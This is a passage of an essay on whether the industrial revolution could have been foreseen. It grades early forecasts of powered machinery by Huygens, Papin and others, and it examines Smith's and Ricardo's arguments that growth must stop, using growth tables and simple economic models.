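# Could the industrial revolution have been predicted? Reasoning from causes and reasoning from precedent

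## What would have counted as predicting the industrial revolution?

The industrial revolution was the shift to powered machinery, fossil fuel and lasting growth in income per head, which began in Britain around 1760. Until then, over most of the world, muscle, wind, running water and firewood supplied nearly all power and heat, and most families lived about as well as their great-grandparents had. England was already something of an exception because it burned coal for heat. By the economist Basil Halperin's rough figures in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, people today are about ten times richer than their great-great-great-grandparents, who were only about twice as rich as people in Roman times.

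No known writer before 1800 forecast all of this, though several came close on one part or another. How close they came depends on what they should have predicted: the engines, the factories, the rise in incomes, or the fact that it began in Britain and not in Holland or China. People also cite the case when they argue over whether AI could speed up growth again.

### What changed in Britain

The cotton industry led the industrial revolution. In the 1760s James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one worker spin many threads at once. Yarn became cheaper, as the IMF (2025) recounts, and so did cloth. People bought more cloth, and weavers' wages rose. Then machines took over weaving too, and hand-loom weavers lost their livelihoods. Richard Arkwright patented a different spinning machine, the water frame, in 1769. It needed a water wheel, so its workers worked together in a mill.

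In the same year James Watt patented an improvement to the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engines had pumped water out of mines since 1712. They filled a cylinder with steam, then cooled the cylinder so that the steam condensed and air pressure drove the piston down. Reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the coal. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and cut coal use by half or more. In the 1780s he added gearing that turned a wheel, so the engine could drive a mill as well as a pump. Even so, water powered much of the early factory system, and steam made little difference to national productivity until after 1830.

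Ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, a fuel made from coal, so the supply of wood no longer limited how much iron they could make. Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* quotes the historian Marie Rowlands on south Staffordshire, where coal-fired blast furnaces began to arrive in 1766. Within a generation, she writes, flames lit the night sky, smoke darkened the day, and people began to call the district the Black Country.

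National output and employment changed less abruptly than the view from Staffordshire might suggest. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) estimates that industrial output grew by 0.63 percent a year from 1700 to 1759, 1.54 percent from 1759 to 1801 and 3 percent from 1801 to 1851. Farming's share of British workers fell from 37 percent in 1759 to 24 percent in 1841, while industry's share rose from 34 percent to 46 percent. About a third of the workforce was therefore already in industry, mostly without powered machines, before the usual starting date of the industrial revolution.

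### What changed in growth

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) fitted straight-line trends to yearly estimates of income per head from 1270 to 1913. The table gives their growth rates and the change in income per head that each rate would produce over 63 years, which is about one lifetime and the span from 1850 to 1913.

| Period | Growth of income per head, percent a year | Gain over 63 years at that rate | Years to double |
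|---|---|---|---|
| 1270 to 1663, outside the Black Death | 0.03 | 2 percent | about 2,300 |
| 1663 to 1707 | 0.84 | 69 percent | 83 |
| 1707 to 1822 | 0.27 | 19 percent | about 260 |
| 1823 to 1913 | 1.03 | 91 percent | 68 |

At the medieval growth rate, average income would rise by 2 percent over a long lifetime, too little to notice among the good and bad harvests. At the Victorian rate of one percent a year, it would nearly double. The Victorian rate is slow by the standards of the later twentieth century, but such sustained growth was new.

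The spurt after 1663 shows why duration matters to the definition. By Broadberry's figures, income per head rose 0.82 percent a year in the second half of the seventeenth century, slightly faster than the 0.74 percent of the first half of the nineteenth. But the population was shrinking slightly in the earlier period, so each person had more land and equipment to work with, and that source of growth runs out. In the later period, income per head rose even though the population was growing by 1.34 percent a year. The economist Simon Kuznets treated this combination of rising population and rising income per head as the distinguishing feature of modern growth.

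*Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) splits the British figures into years of growth and years of decline. Income per head rose in 52 percent of years between 1700 and 1750 and in 54 percent between 1750 and 1800, but the average rise in a good year fell from 2.85 to 2.47 percent. The improvement came from milder bad years. To foresee it, a forecaster would have had to predict that the next great reversal would not come.

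Historians still disagree about these numbers, mostly about how much of the gain came before 1800. Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a much sharper break, with efficiency growth rising from near zero to near 1 percent a year within about fifty years of 1800. A graph in The New York Review of Books shows the average English person no better off in 1800 than in 1200. But neither side finds a sustained rise in the Middle Ages like that of the nineteenth century.

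### Why gains used to disappear

Economists explain the long flat stretch with a mechanism that takes its name from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who set it out in 1798. In a Malthusian economy population growth absorbs gains in output, so that income per head does not rise for long. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write the core of it as an equation for the wage:

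$$W = (1-\alpha)\,A\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, and L is the number of workers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production depends on land. More workers on the same land lower the wage, because the extra workers must work poorer soil or crowd onto the good soil.

Suppose α is one half and a valley of 1,000 people adopts a better plough that raises productivity by 10 percent. At first, the wage also rises by 10 percent. But better-fed families lose fewer children, so the population grows until it reaches 1,210 and the wage is back where it started.

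Something like this experiment happened in reverse in England. Plague roughly halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. From 1450 to 1600 the population recovered and wages fell. Bouscasse and colleagues find that by 1630 the country had returned to almost the same combination of wages and population as in 1300. Crafts and Mills see a weaker effect of population on living standards, since in their figures income per head stayed about 36 percent higher after the Black Death. The first result is based on the daily wages of building workers and the second on total output per person, and economists have not settled which measure is the better guide.

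However strong the mechanism was, it worked slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that half the effect of a plague on population remained a century later. Wages could therefore rise for several generations in a country that had not escaped the mechanism, so people living at the time would have struggled to tell a temporary rise from a lasting change.

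In the equation, a way out could also come from A growing faster than population can follow, or from α falling. Growing firewood and horse fodder takes up land, while mining coal takes up hardly any, so each steam engine that replaced a horse made production depend less on land. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth of output during the industrial revolution to this shift. Why it happened in Britain when it did is a separate and much-disputed question.

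### Two ways of forecasting

Someone in 1750 could have forecast the economy in two ways. First-principles forecasting means predicting from a model of causes, such as physical laws, incentives or limits on resources. The wage equation is such a model, though nobody had written it down then. Precedent-based forecasting, which psychologists call the outside view, means predicting from past trends or from how often comparable events have occurred. The past cases the forecaster compares with the new one are the reference class, and how often an outcome occurs among them is its base rate.

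In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives a well-known example of reasoning from causes conflicting with reasoning from precedent. In 1976 he was on a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, the members estimated from their own plan and progress that the rest would take about two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a colleague who knew of other such teams, how those had fared. According to McKinsey Quarterly, Fox estimated that 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway. The job took eight years and nobody ever used the textbook, according to *Part 3, Chapter 23* of LitCharts' study guide to the book.

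Reasoning from precedent won that contest easily, but it had a good reference class to draw on. Planners have since formalized the method, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its use on a tram line in Edinburgh, where they could compare the project with decades of cost records from other transport projects. Reasoning from causes can work better when something important has changed. If a commuter's drive has taken half an hour on two hundred mornings, and she hears on the radio that the bridge on her route has closed, the closure is a better guide to today's drive than the earlier mornings are.

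Most real forecasts combine reasoning from causes with reasoning from precedent. Fox's figures were useful only because the other teams faced similar troubles, and deciding that the troubles were similar is a judgement about causes. The commuter needs some experience of detours to guess how late she will be. The two methods are harder to combine well for the industrial revolution because it is unclear what belongs in the reference class, which might contain every earlier invention, every earlier period of prosperity, or nothing at all.

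### Four grades of prediction

Mokyr groups historians of the period by what they think mattered most: competitive markets, the factory and the firm, the growth of national economic totals, or technology. A prediction could therefore be right by one school's standard and not by the others'. If the industrial revolution is defined by powered machinery, fossil fuel and lasting growth, it makes sense to grade predictions on a four-level scale.

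1. Particular machines. The writer describes a device that later existed and says what it would do, for instance a ship that moves without sails or oars.
2. A general source of mechanical power used across many trades. It is not enough to foresee a better pump; the writer must see that the same power could spin, hammer, grind and haul.
3. Lasting growth of income per head. The writer expects ordinary people to go on getting richer for generations, with population rising and no return to the old level.
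4. The place and rough date. The writer names Britain, or a region not much larger, and is right to within a generation or two.

The grades get roughly harder going down the list, but a forecaster could meet a later one without meeting the earlier ones. A philosopher could expect endless improvement in human welfare without any idea that steam would contribute to it. The opposite, meeting the grade for machines but not the one for incomes, was common. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo, as Mokyr notes, knew the new technology of their day well, and most political economists still rejected the idea that growth could go on indefinitely.

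The confidence of a prediction should count as well. Writing that something is possible is a weaker claim than writing that it is likely, and would have given a reader in 1750 much less reason to act.

### The trouble with hindsight

Observers could recognise the progress of British industry without foreseeing that it would continue. In 1814 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years without "wonder and astonishment", but he was describing what had already happened. Mokyr thinks that in 1815, half a century after the spinning jenny, it was still impossible to tell whether this progress was temporary or would sustain itself. Even the name "industrial revolution" came later. French and Belgian writers were using it in the 1830s, and it became popular in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures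 appeared in 1884.

The growth figures also depend on hindsight. Nobody in the eighteenth century had a series for income per head. Modern scholars built one from manorial accounts, probate inventories, customs records and other sources. They weighted farming, industry and services by starting from a table of the economy in 1841 and working backwards. Crafts and Mills then chose 1663, 1707 and 1822 as turning points partly by eye, when they could see the whole series up to 1913. A statistician in 1825 would have had only three years of data after the last turning point.

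A fair test therefore uses only what a diligent inquirer could have found out or worked out at the time, which is more than any one person knew. This includes wages and grain prices, parish registers, the performance of existing engines, and the histories of Rome and Holland. It excludes thermodynamics, which Sadi Carnot began in 1824, and knowledge of the outcome. Any modern reader, human or not, will have difficulty setting the outcome aside. A language model that has read about later events may only be remembering what it seems to predict, so Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one only on texts from 1700 to 1913.

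A writer's failed predictions have to count along with the successful ones. People in every century have predicted marvels, so a scholar who searches old books for steamships will find a few. A writer who predicted steamships, perpetual lamps and the transmutation of lead with equal confidence deserves some credit for the steamships, but a reader at the time could not have known which of the three predictions to believe.

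## Did anyone before 1800 foresee powered machines?

Several people did. In 1673 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens described an engine that could grind corn, lift building stone and drive vehicles. In 1690 Denis Papin, who had worked under him in Paris, proposed using steam to get the same kind of power. Both men explained why their engines should work and built trial versions. Other writers had described self-moving cars and flying machines long before, but gave much weaker reasons. Of the six best-known candidates, the most successful foresaw a general source of power used across many trades. None of them predicted lasting growth in incomes or said where it would begin.

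### Machines without an engine

Roger Bacon, an English friar, wrote a letter on the wonders of art and nature in about 1260, or perhaps the 1270s. He wanted to show that skill and nature could outdo magic. In the excerpt that Lapham's Quarterly prints as Bacon's *In the Cloud*, he lists a ship that one man can steer and that outruns a ship full of oarsmen, a car that moves without any living creature to pull it, and a flying device whose passenger turns a crank to make its wings beat. He did not say what would push the car.

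A few lines later, Bacon says that people had already built such machines, in antiquity and in his own day, except perhaps the flying machine, which he had not seen, so he was not looking ahead. He seems to have trusted old stories, including one in which Alexander the Great went under the sea in a submarine. This is odd because, as the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science explains, he held that experience should confirm and correct what people learn from books. Bacon did name devices that later existed, so he counts as having foreseen particular machines, but only on a generous reading.

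Later readers assumed an engine that Bacon had not described. In an article reproduced on Dickens Journals Online, a Victorian magazine writer recognised "the steamer of our own day" in Bacon's ship, although the translation in the same article gives the ship oars.

In *New Atlantis* (1627), the English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon wrote about what people might one day achieve. The book describes an imaginary island with a research institute called Salomon's House. Its fellows have engines that produce faster and stronger motions than any in Europe, boats that travel under water, "some degrees of flying in the air", and some perpetual-motion machines. The fellows get their power from waterfalls and wind, as European mills did.

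Bacon reasoned that people who understand causes can produce effects. That is a reason to expect inventions in general, but it gives little indication of which ones, and his machines again reach only the first grade. He was better at predicting how people would come to invent things. Twelve of the institute's fellows travel abroad to collect books and experiments, while others at home try new experiments, tabulate the results and look for uses. This is far closer to a modern laboratory than his engines are to modern engines, though the four grades don't measure that kind of foresight.

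In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve. The transcript published by the Royal Society (2010) begins with the prolongation of life and ends with varnishes that give off perfume when rubbed. A press release, the Royal Society's *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010), calls the items "forecasts", but they are better described as wishes, because Boyle gave no reasons or dates. By 1850 a generous judge could have counted as fulfilled his wishes for flight (by balloon), long stays under water (in diving suits), a reliable way to find longitude, drugs that take away pain, and a ship that sails in all winds. But nobody could cure wounds at a distance, grow to gigantic size or make a perpetual light.

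How many items on Boyle's list count as successes depends largely on who is judging. Nautilus counts today's longer lives as a success, but suggests that, as an alchemist, he really wanted an elixir. The list adds little to the evidence of foresight from Francis Bacon, because Boyle copied most of it from Bacon's own list of desired discoveries, according to the Royal Society (2018). No item on Boyle's list names a source of power.

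### An engine driven by the weight of the air

By the 1670s an educated person could work out why an engine should be possible, starting from the fact that air has weight. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and upended it in a dish of mercury. The column sank until it stood about 76 centimetres high and then stopped, because the air pressing on the dish held it up. Air therefore presses on everything as hard as a 76-centimetre layer of mercury would, which comes to about ten tonnes on a square metre. Nobody notices, because it presses from all sides at once. But if someone removes the air from beneath a piston, the air above drives the piston down. The force is the pressure of the air, p, multiplied by the area of a piston of diameter d:

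$$F = p\,\frac{\pi d^2}{4}$$

The cylinder in Newcomen's engine of 1712 was about 53 centimetres across, which gives an area of about 0.22 square metres. Normal air pressure is about 101,300 newtons per square metre, so with a perfect vacuum in the cylinder, air would push on the piston with a force of about 22,300 newtons, equal to the weight of 2.3 tonnes. A cylinder twice as wide would give four times the force.

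In papers of 1673, now in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXII* (1950), Huygens calculated that the air would press on a piston one foot across with a force of about 1,800 pounds. In the Paris units of his day, that is within a few percent of the modern answer. To get the air out from under the piston, he used gunpowder. He fixed the piston at the top of an upright cylinder and screwed a small box of powder, with a smouldering match in it, into the bottom. When the powder caught fire, the flame drove the air out through wet leather hoses, which the outside air immediately squashed shut. Air pressure then pushed the piston down, pulling a rope over a pulley. The rope could be used to pull loads of any kind.

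The trials went only partly to plan. In a cylinder two and a half inches wide, six grains of powder drove out five-sixths of the air. In one a foot wide, a larger charge drove out half, and doubling the charge hardly helped. The leftover air did more harm than those fractions suggest, because the falling piston squeezed it and it pushed back harder and harder. Boyle had found in the 1660s that halving the volume of trapped air doubles its pressure. If a share r of the air stays behind, the work done in one stroke, w, as a share of what a perfect vacuum would give, is

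$$w = 1 - r - r\ln\frac{1}{r}$$

Huygens's engine does 53 percent of the ideal work with a sixth of the air left in the cylinder, but only 15 percent with half left, and the piston then stops halfway down. Even at that level, his foot-wide cylinder could lift weights and the men pulling on its rope, as he told his brother in a letter in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VII*.

Huygens thought such an engine could do most of the work that people and animals did, such as raising stones for buildings, pumping water for fountains, and turning corn mills where there was no room for horses. Unlike a horse, it would cost nothing to keep while idle. The cylinder could be light, because its round shape resisted the pressure of the air like an arch. He concluded that a strong, light motor would make new kinds of vehicle possible on land and water, and perhaps in the air, since the great obstacle to flight had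 been the lack of such a motor. He admitted that a flying machine would still take a great deal of science and invention.

Huygens made the best forecast of powered machinery of any of the six. It covers building, water supply, milling and transport, so it meets the grade for a general source of power, and his reasoning about flight was right. But he claimed only that these uses were possible.

Papin, a French Protestant who had left France for London and then Germany, began by trying to move power over long distances. He wanted a water wheel to work an air pump, which would suck air through pipes from under a piston far away. The nineteenth-century science writer Dionysius Lardner pointed out, in *Denis Papin, 1695*, that this would only have moved the water wheel's power somewhere else, minus friction. Papin then took up Huygens's gunpowder cylinder and found that a fifth of the air always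 stayed behind, which he said cost half the effect. (The formula gives 48 percent of the ideal.)

Papin's solution was to boil water instead. He described it in a paper of 1690, which Hachette's *Histoire des machines à vapeur* prints in full in French. Hot steam pushes like air, but when it cools it turns back into a little water, leaving the space almost empty. Papin put a few millimetres of water in the bottom of a thin metal tube, with a piston resting on it, and lit a fire underneath. The steam raised the piston until a latch caught its rod. He took away the fire, the steam condensed, and when he released the latch the air drove the piston down. This lifted 60 pounds, though the tube weighed only five ounces.

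He then considered a larger tube, two feet wide, which would lift about 8,000 pounds. He thought that with a fire moving from tube to tube, the engine could raise that load four feet every minute. This is roughly one horsepower in the unit Watt later defined. He suggested using the power to draw water and ore from mines, throw iron shot and drive ships against the wind, and left readers to devise machinery for other purposes.

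He worked out the ship in some detail. Rowers were heavy, took up space, were sometimes hard to find, and had to be fed even in port, whereas the tubes would burn wood only when they were working. Since the tubes could not easily pull oars, he proposed paddle wheels like those on a horse-driven boat he had seen in London, which had left the royal barge and its sixteen rowers far behind. Toothed piston rods would turn the axle, and three or four tubes would work in turn to keep it moving. His proposal meets the grade for particular machines very well and the grade for general power in part, since he described fewer trades than Huygens had.

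### What the calculation left out

Neither man could work out the cost of fuel from air pressure. Papin wrote in his paper that wood was cheap, but he gave no figure for how much each stroke would burn. In his design, the fire had to heat the metal tube as well as the water, and the tube had to cool again before the piston could fall. He imagined foot-wide tubes weighing 40 pounds. On modern figures, heating that much iron from room temperature to the boiling point of water takes roughly four times as much heat as making enough steam to fill the tube. Nobody could have calculated this in 1690, because Joseph Black didn't measure how much heat steam and metals absorb until the 1760s. But Papin could have learned something about fuel use by weighing his firewood.

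Force is also different from power, which depends on the number of strokes in an hour. Huygens boasted that a cylinder three feet wide would pull harder than forty horses, but someone had to reload it with powder and a lit match for every pull. The Engines of Our Ingenuity puts Papin's steam engine at thirty working strokes an hour at best. Newcomen's engine of 1712 made about twelve a minute, because he sprayed cold water into the cylinder instead of waiting for it to cool.

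Huygens and Papin both knew that workshops might not be able to make the cylinders they needed. In December 1673 Huygens tried a foot-wide tin cylinder lined with plaster. He needed more than 400 pounds of force just to start pulling the piston back up, and concluded that the tube was narrower at the bottom than at the top. He thought a full-size engine would work with a well-made cylinder, but that a smooth metal one of even width would be rather difficult to make. Papin said the main difficulty was the lack of a factory that could easily forge large tubes. John Wilkinson's boring mill solved this problem for Watt only in the 1770s.

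The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, in *Dionysius Papin, M.D., F.R.S*, adds that Papin tried to drain mines in Auvergne and Westphalia but failed because he could not make and keep a good enough vacuum. Smiles thought this was because Papin was not a mechanic. Smiles made a career of praising practical men, so he was likely to favour that explanation, but Newcomen, a Devon blacksmith, did succeed with much the same kind of engine. According to MacTutor, Newcomen developed his engine independently of Papin. MacTutor also notes that Papin saw an advantage in his own design because it needed only low-pressure steam, which vessels of the time could hold.

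The range of uses was hard to see even after engines were running. In the 1790s, when Watt's engines were already turning mills, Charles Hutton's dictionary, reproduced by From Old Books, still defined the steam engine as a machine for raising water. Hutton did think that without the engine England would probably have had no coal fires left, because miners had already dug out all the coal they could reach without it. Papin, who had firewood in mind, gave no hint that coal would one day let engines multiply without needing land to grow their fuel.

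On society, Huygens and Papin wrote nothing beyond the saving of horses, rowers and their keep. Neither asked what the rowers would do instead.

### Erasmus Darwin and engines already at work

A forecaster in 1791 could see steam engines at work. Erasmus Darwin, a physician and the grandfather of Charles, was a friend of Watt's. In November 1789 he wrote to ask Watt what the world might know about the engines, for a poem he was writing "for pay not for fame". The poem, the first part of *The Botanic Garden*, describes steam pumping mines, blowing furnaces, supplying towns with water, grinding corn and stamping coins, all of which engines were already doing. Darwin then predicts that steam will power transport: "Soon shall thy arm, UNCONQUER'D STEAM! afar / Drag the slow barge". Steam will also drive a "rapid car" and carry a flying chariot, from which warriors will alarm the crowds below.

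Darwin's notes are more cautious. He saw reason to believe that steam might in time row barges and move carriages along roads. This took little foresight, since John Fitch had carried passengers by steamboat on the Delaware in 1790. On flight, he argued that balloons could not lift heavy loads, so people would need steam or "some other explosive material", which he thought they would probably discover within another half century, by about 1841. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with a petrol engine, so he was right about the kind of power but about sixty years too early. He also thought that cheaper gunpowder would probably replace steam for moving machinery.

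Erasmus Darwin reaches the grade for a general source of power, but much of what he wrote reported what engines already did. At the works of Matthew Boulton, Watt's partner, a steam engine drove the coining presses, and Darwin wrote that four boys of ten or twelve could strike 30,000 guineas in an hour. He concluded that nobody could forge such good coins, so fewer forgers would hang. He did not ask what would happen to wages, or to other coiners, if machines did the same for every trade.

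### Futures without industry

Two well-known eighteenth-century books described whole future societies but left out powered industry. *The Reign of George VI, 1900-1925*, published anonymously in London in 1763, is mostly about war. I. F. Clarke, a historian of future fiction, summarises the opening in *The Reign of George VI, a Fantasy of 1763*: Russia advances across Europe, the Tsar overruns Denmark and Norway, and his growing fleet threatens Britain. Futility Closet's *A Look Ahead* (2012) quotes the passage in which the King beats the Russians outside Vienna in May 1918. The war is fought with sieges and batteries of guns, and the two armies draw up on a plain much as they would have in the 1760s.

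Trade does grow in the novel. Boston 1775's *Never made the least attempt to shake off the authority of Great-Britain* (2025) quotes a passage in which the American colonies boost British manufactures and build fine ships for the navy. In 1920 the colonies have eleven million people and have never tried to break away. The United States actually had about 106 million people by then, and the colonists declared independence thirteen years after the novel came out.

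Louis-Sébastien Mercier's *The Year 2440* (1771) was far more popular. A man falls asleep in Paris and wakes up centuries later in a clean, airy city with no army (SF Encyclopedia, *Mercier, Louis-Sébastien*). The literary scholar Trousson (1982), in *Du millénarisme à la théorie du progrès*, writes that science has made life more comfortable in this future but the economy is still mostly agricultural, and that Mercier did not suspect that industrial growth was about to begin. Trousson calls this future the present with its faults removed. Yet Mercier did expect improvement to continue, since his Parisians think they are only halfway up the ladder. The philosopher Condorcet took this idea of open-ended progress further in the 1790s.

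These books are weak evidence of what people expected from machines, because their authors were arguing about politics. Marginal Revolution's *That was then, that was then* (2026) reports the historian Fred Anderson's view that the English novel is a comment on the peace of 1763, which its author thought too generous to France. Mercier was attacking despotism and intolerance. Still, both writers could set their books more than a century ahead and leave the economy much as it was.

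They also show how easily fiction can match later events by accident. The English novel has a great war in 1918, a peace made in Paris in 1920 and a King George VI, although the real one came to the throne in 1936. Its author had no insight into any of this. In 1799 Mercier claimed that his own book had foretold the French Revolution, down to the adoption of the round hat, although in 1787 he had written that monarchy would always be the best form of government.

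### Telling the good forecasts from the bad

| Writer | Best hits | Wrong or unfulfilled | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Bacon, c. 1260 | Self-moving car, flight | Believed most of his machines already existed | Particular machines |
| Francis Bacon, 1627 | Submarines, flight, organised research | Perpetual motion | Particular machines |
| Robert Boyle, 1660s | Flight, longitude, drugs against pain | Curing wounds at a distance, gigantic size, perpetual light | Particular machines, as wishes |
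| Huygens, 1673 | One light engine for mills, building and vehicles | Gunpowder as the everyday fuel, engine-powered catapults in place of cannon | General power |
| Papin, 1690 | Steam pumps, paddle steamers | Steam-thrown cannonballs, a fire moved from tube to tube | General power, in part |
| Darwin, 1791 | Steamboats, steam carriages, war from the air | Flight by about 1841, gunpowder in place of steam | General power, once it existed |

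The correct predictions are mostly about transport. None of the six singled out cotton spinning, which led the industrial revolution. All except Papin wrote about flight, but people had dreamed of flying since antiquity, so that agreement is better evidence of what people wanted than of what any of these writers had worked out.

A careful reader at the time could have rejected some of the bad forecasts. In his 1673 book on the pendulum clock, Huygens based his theory on the principle that a set of weights cannot raise its own centre of gravity, which rules out the usual designs for perpetual motion. A reader who asked what would drive each machine would also have rejected most of Roger Bacon's list and much of Boyle's. Huygens and Papin could answer that question for their engines. They stated the force in pounds, reported trials that others could repeat, and described the remaining problems.

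Some machines that failed would also have passed the same test. Gunpowder engines and steam-powered guns relied on the same sound physics as the steam pump. To reject them, a reader would have needed to compare costs, and nobody had the figures. Past trials could also mislead. Someone who knew in 1705 that Papin's engines had failed to drain mines on the Continent had good reason to doubt steam, seven years before Newcomen's engine drained a mine in England.

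Timing was even harder to predict. Papin's argument for steam pumps and Huygens's argument for powered flight were both correct, but the pump took 22 years to arrive and the aeroplane took 230. A reader could not have worked out from the arguments which would come first. None of the six made predictions about wages, population or living standards, so there was nothing to test on those subjects.

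## Why did Smith and Ricardo conclude that growth must end?

The classical economists, British writers from Adam Smith to John Stuart Mill, took up living standards, which Huygens and Papin had not addressed. They asked how rich a country could become and reasoned to much the same conclusion, that growth slows and finally stops in a stationary state, where capital and population no longer increase. David Ricardo, who gave the argument its most exact form, died in 1823. Over the next ninety years, British income per head rose about two and a half times, according to Crafts and Mills's figures.

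Their reasoning was careful, and most of its steps still look sound:

1. Production needs land as well as labour and capital, because land grows the food that workers eat and the materials they work on.
2. Good land is limited.
3. As more labour and capital go onto the land, each addition yields less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns.
4. Workers still have to eat, so as food gets harder to grow, wages take more of what the employer receives and profits fall.
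5. People invest for the sake of profit. When profits are low enough, they stop.
6. Without new capital to employ more workers, population stops growing too.

The conclusion also depends on better tools and methods coming too rarely to make up for the falling yields.

### Smith's evidence from interest rates

Smith gave an early version of the argument in *Of the Profits of Stock* ("stock" meaning capital), a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He argued that when many rich merchants invest in the same trade, they undercut each other and lower its profits, and that the same happens in every trade when capital grows throughout the economy. A country that had acquired its "full complement of riches", meaning all that its soil, climate, position and laws allowed, would have low profits and low wages and could grow no further.

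Nobody could measure the average profit of a whole country, so Smith used interest rates as a guide. In England the legal maximum had fallen from 10 percent under Henry VIII to 5 percent under Queen Anne, and by the middle of the eighteenth century people with good credit paid 3.5 to 4.5 percent. Rates were higher in Scotland and France, which were poorer. In Holland, which was richer, private borrowers paid 3 percent and the government 2, and Smith thought the country was getting close to being as rich as it could be. Rates in the American colonies had been falling as settlers took up the best land, near the coast and rivers, and moved on to worse land.

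Falling interest rates don't by themselves show that profitable investments were running out. Smith pointed out in the same chapter that lenders charge more where the courts don't enforce contracts, so some of the decline in English rates could have come from safer lending. He also thought that new territory and new branches of trade could raise profits again, as they had after the Seven Years' War. If new trades kept appearing, profits would not have to settle at their minimum.

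Smith predicted a limit to growth but gave no date for it, and he did not think it was near. He wrote that perhaps no country had ever reached its full complement of riches. Even China, which had long been stationary, might have grown richer under different laws. England's wealth seemed to him to have been growing "faster and faster" since the time of Henry VIII.

Smith had a precedent in Holland as well as a theory. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, shows that England was closely following the Dutch. About 40 percent of Dutch workers farmed in the 1670s, and the English share was the same in 1800. By 1700 a third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, but then their economy stalled, and by 1800 the urban share had fallen below 30 percent. Anyone who expected England to grow as Holland had therefore had reason to expect that growth to stall.

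### Ricardo's figures

Ricardo, a stockbroker who had made a fortune and retired to think about economics, worked through the argument with numbers in *On Profits*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ten men on the best land grow 180 quarters of wheat a year (a quarter is eight bushels, or just over 200 kilograms). The next ten, working either worse land or the same land as the first ten, add only 170. The ten after that add 160, and so on.

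The price of wheat has to cover the cost of growing it on the poorest land in use. If 180 quarters sold at £4 each, for £720, and the same labour grows only 170 quarters on poorer land, those 170 must also sell for £720, so the price rises to about £4.24. Farmers on better land don't keep the extra money, because their landlords raise the rent by the same amount. Every farmer is left with £720 to divide between wages and profit. Each labourer eats three quarters of wheat a year and spends £12 on everything else, so wages must rise when the price of wheat rises.

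| Wheat added by the last ten men, quarters | Price of a quarter | Wages of ten men | Farmer's profit | Profit on a capital of £3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | £4.00 | £240 | £480 | 16.0 percent |
| 170 | £4.24 | £247 | £473 | 15.8 percent |
| 160 | £4.50 | £255 | £465 | 15.5 percent |
| 150 | £4.80 | £264 | £456 | 15.2 percent |
| 140 | £5.14 | £274 | £446 | 14.9 percent |
| 36 | £20.00 | £720 | nothing | 0 percent |

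If q is the amount that the last ten men add, Ricardo's assumptions give

$$\text{profit} = 720 - 10\left(12 + 3\times\frac{720}{q}\right) = 600 - \frac{21{,}600}{q}$$

Profit disappears when q is 36, but Ricardo expected investment to stop long before that, since nobody takes risks for a tiny return. If farmers insisted on a 5 percent return, or £150, they would stop investing when the last ten men added 48 quarters. By then the landlord of the best farm, who at first received no rent, would be taking 132 of its 180 quarters.

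Profits fall slowly at first in this example. Yields drop by more than a fifth between the first row and the fifth, while the profit rate falls by about one percentage point. Ricardo noted that the real fall would be quicker, because a farmer's capital consists largely of grain and animals, which also become more expensive. He said he had picked his figures at random to illustrate the principle, so they show which way profits move if nothing else changes, but not how fast.

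The speed matters because something else was changing. Ricardo wrote that better machinery and discoveries in farming "happily checked" the fall in profits at repeated intervals. The economist Donald Harris makes the contest easier to see. Harris (2007), in *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*, imagines an economy that produces only grain, where capital is the grain that employers pay out as wages before the harvest. The rate of profit r is then

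$$r = \frac{m}{w} - 1$$

where m is the grain that the last worker adds in a year and w is the wage in grain. If the wage is 10 quarters and the last worker adds 12, profit is 20 percent. If the last worker adds only 10.5, it is 5 percent. More workers on the same land push m down, and better methods push it up. Ricardo measured neither effect, yet he concluded that the outcome was permanent because of "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

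Harris also doubts the argument about population, because extra workers take many years to be born and grow up. A burst of investment would bid up wages long before then, so the birth rate alone could hardly have supplied the labour for growth or kept wages down while growth lasted.

### Why land limited heat and power too

Ricardo's example is about food, but the historian E. A. Wrigley thinks the limit applied much more widely. He uses the term "organic economy" for a society that gets almost all its energy and materials from plants and animals, and so from land. Wrigley (2010) explains in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that plants capture only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, and nearly everything that people in such an economy make or do has to come from that captured energy.

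Britain's woodland could not have fuelled the railways, however skilfully it was managed. An acre of managed woodland yields one or two tons of dry wood a year, and two tons of wood give about as much heat as one ton of coal. Making a ton of bar iron took around 30 tons of wood. Wrigley calculates that forests covering half of Britain would have supported an output of perhaps 1.25 million tons of bar iron a year. British furnaces were producing that much pig iron by the late 1830s, and eight times as much by the early twentieth century.

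Mechanical power was scarce for a similar reason. A man needs about 1,500 kilocalories a day to stay alive, so one who eats 2,500 has only 1,000 left for work. A horse can do about six times as much farm work as a man, but it eats hay and oats, which take land to grow. Wind and water did not depend on crops, but even at their peak they supplied no more than 3 percent of the energy used in England and Wales. Most materials, such as wool, leather, flax, tallow and timber, also came from fields and woods. So a country that wanted more cloth, iron and bread at once had to find land for all three.

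### What coal replaced

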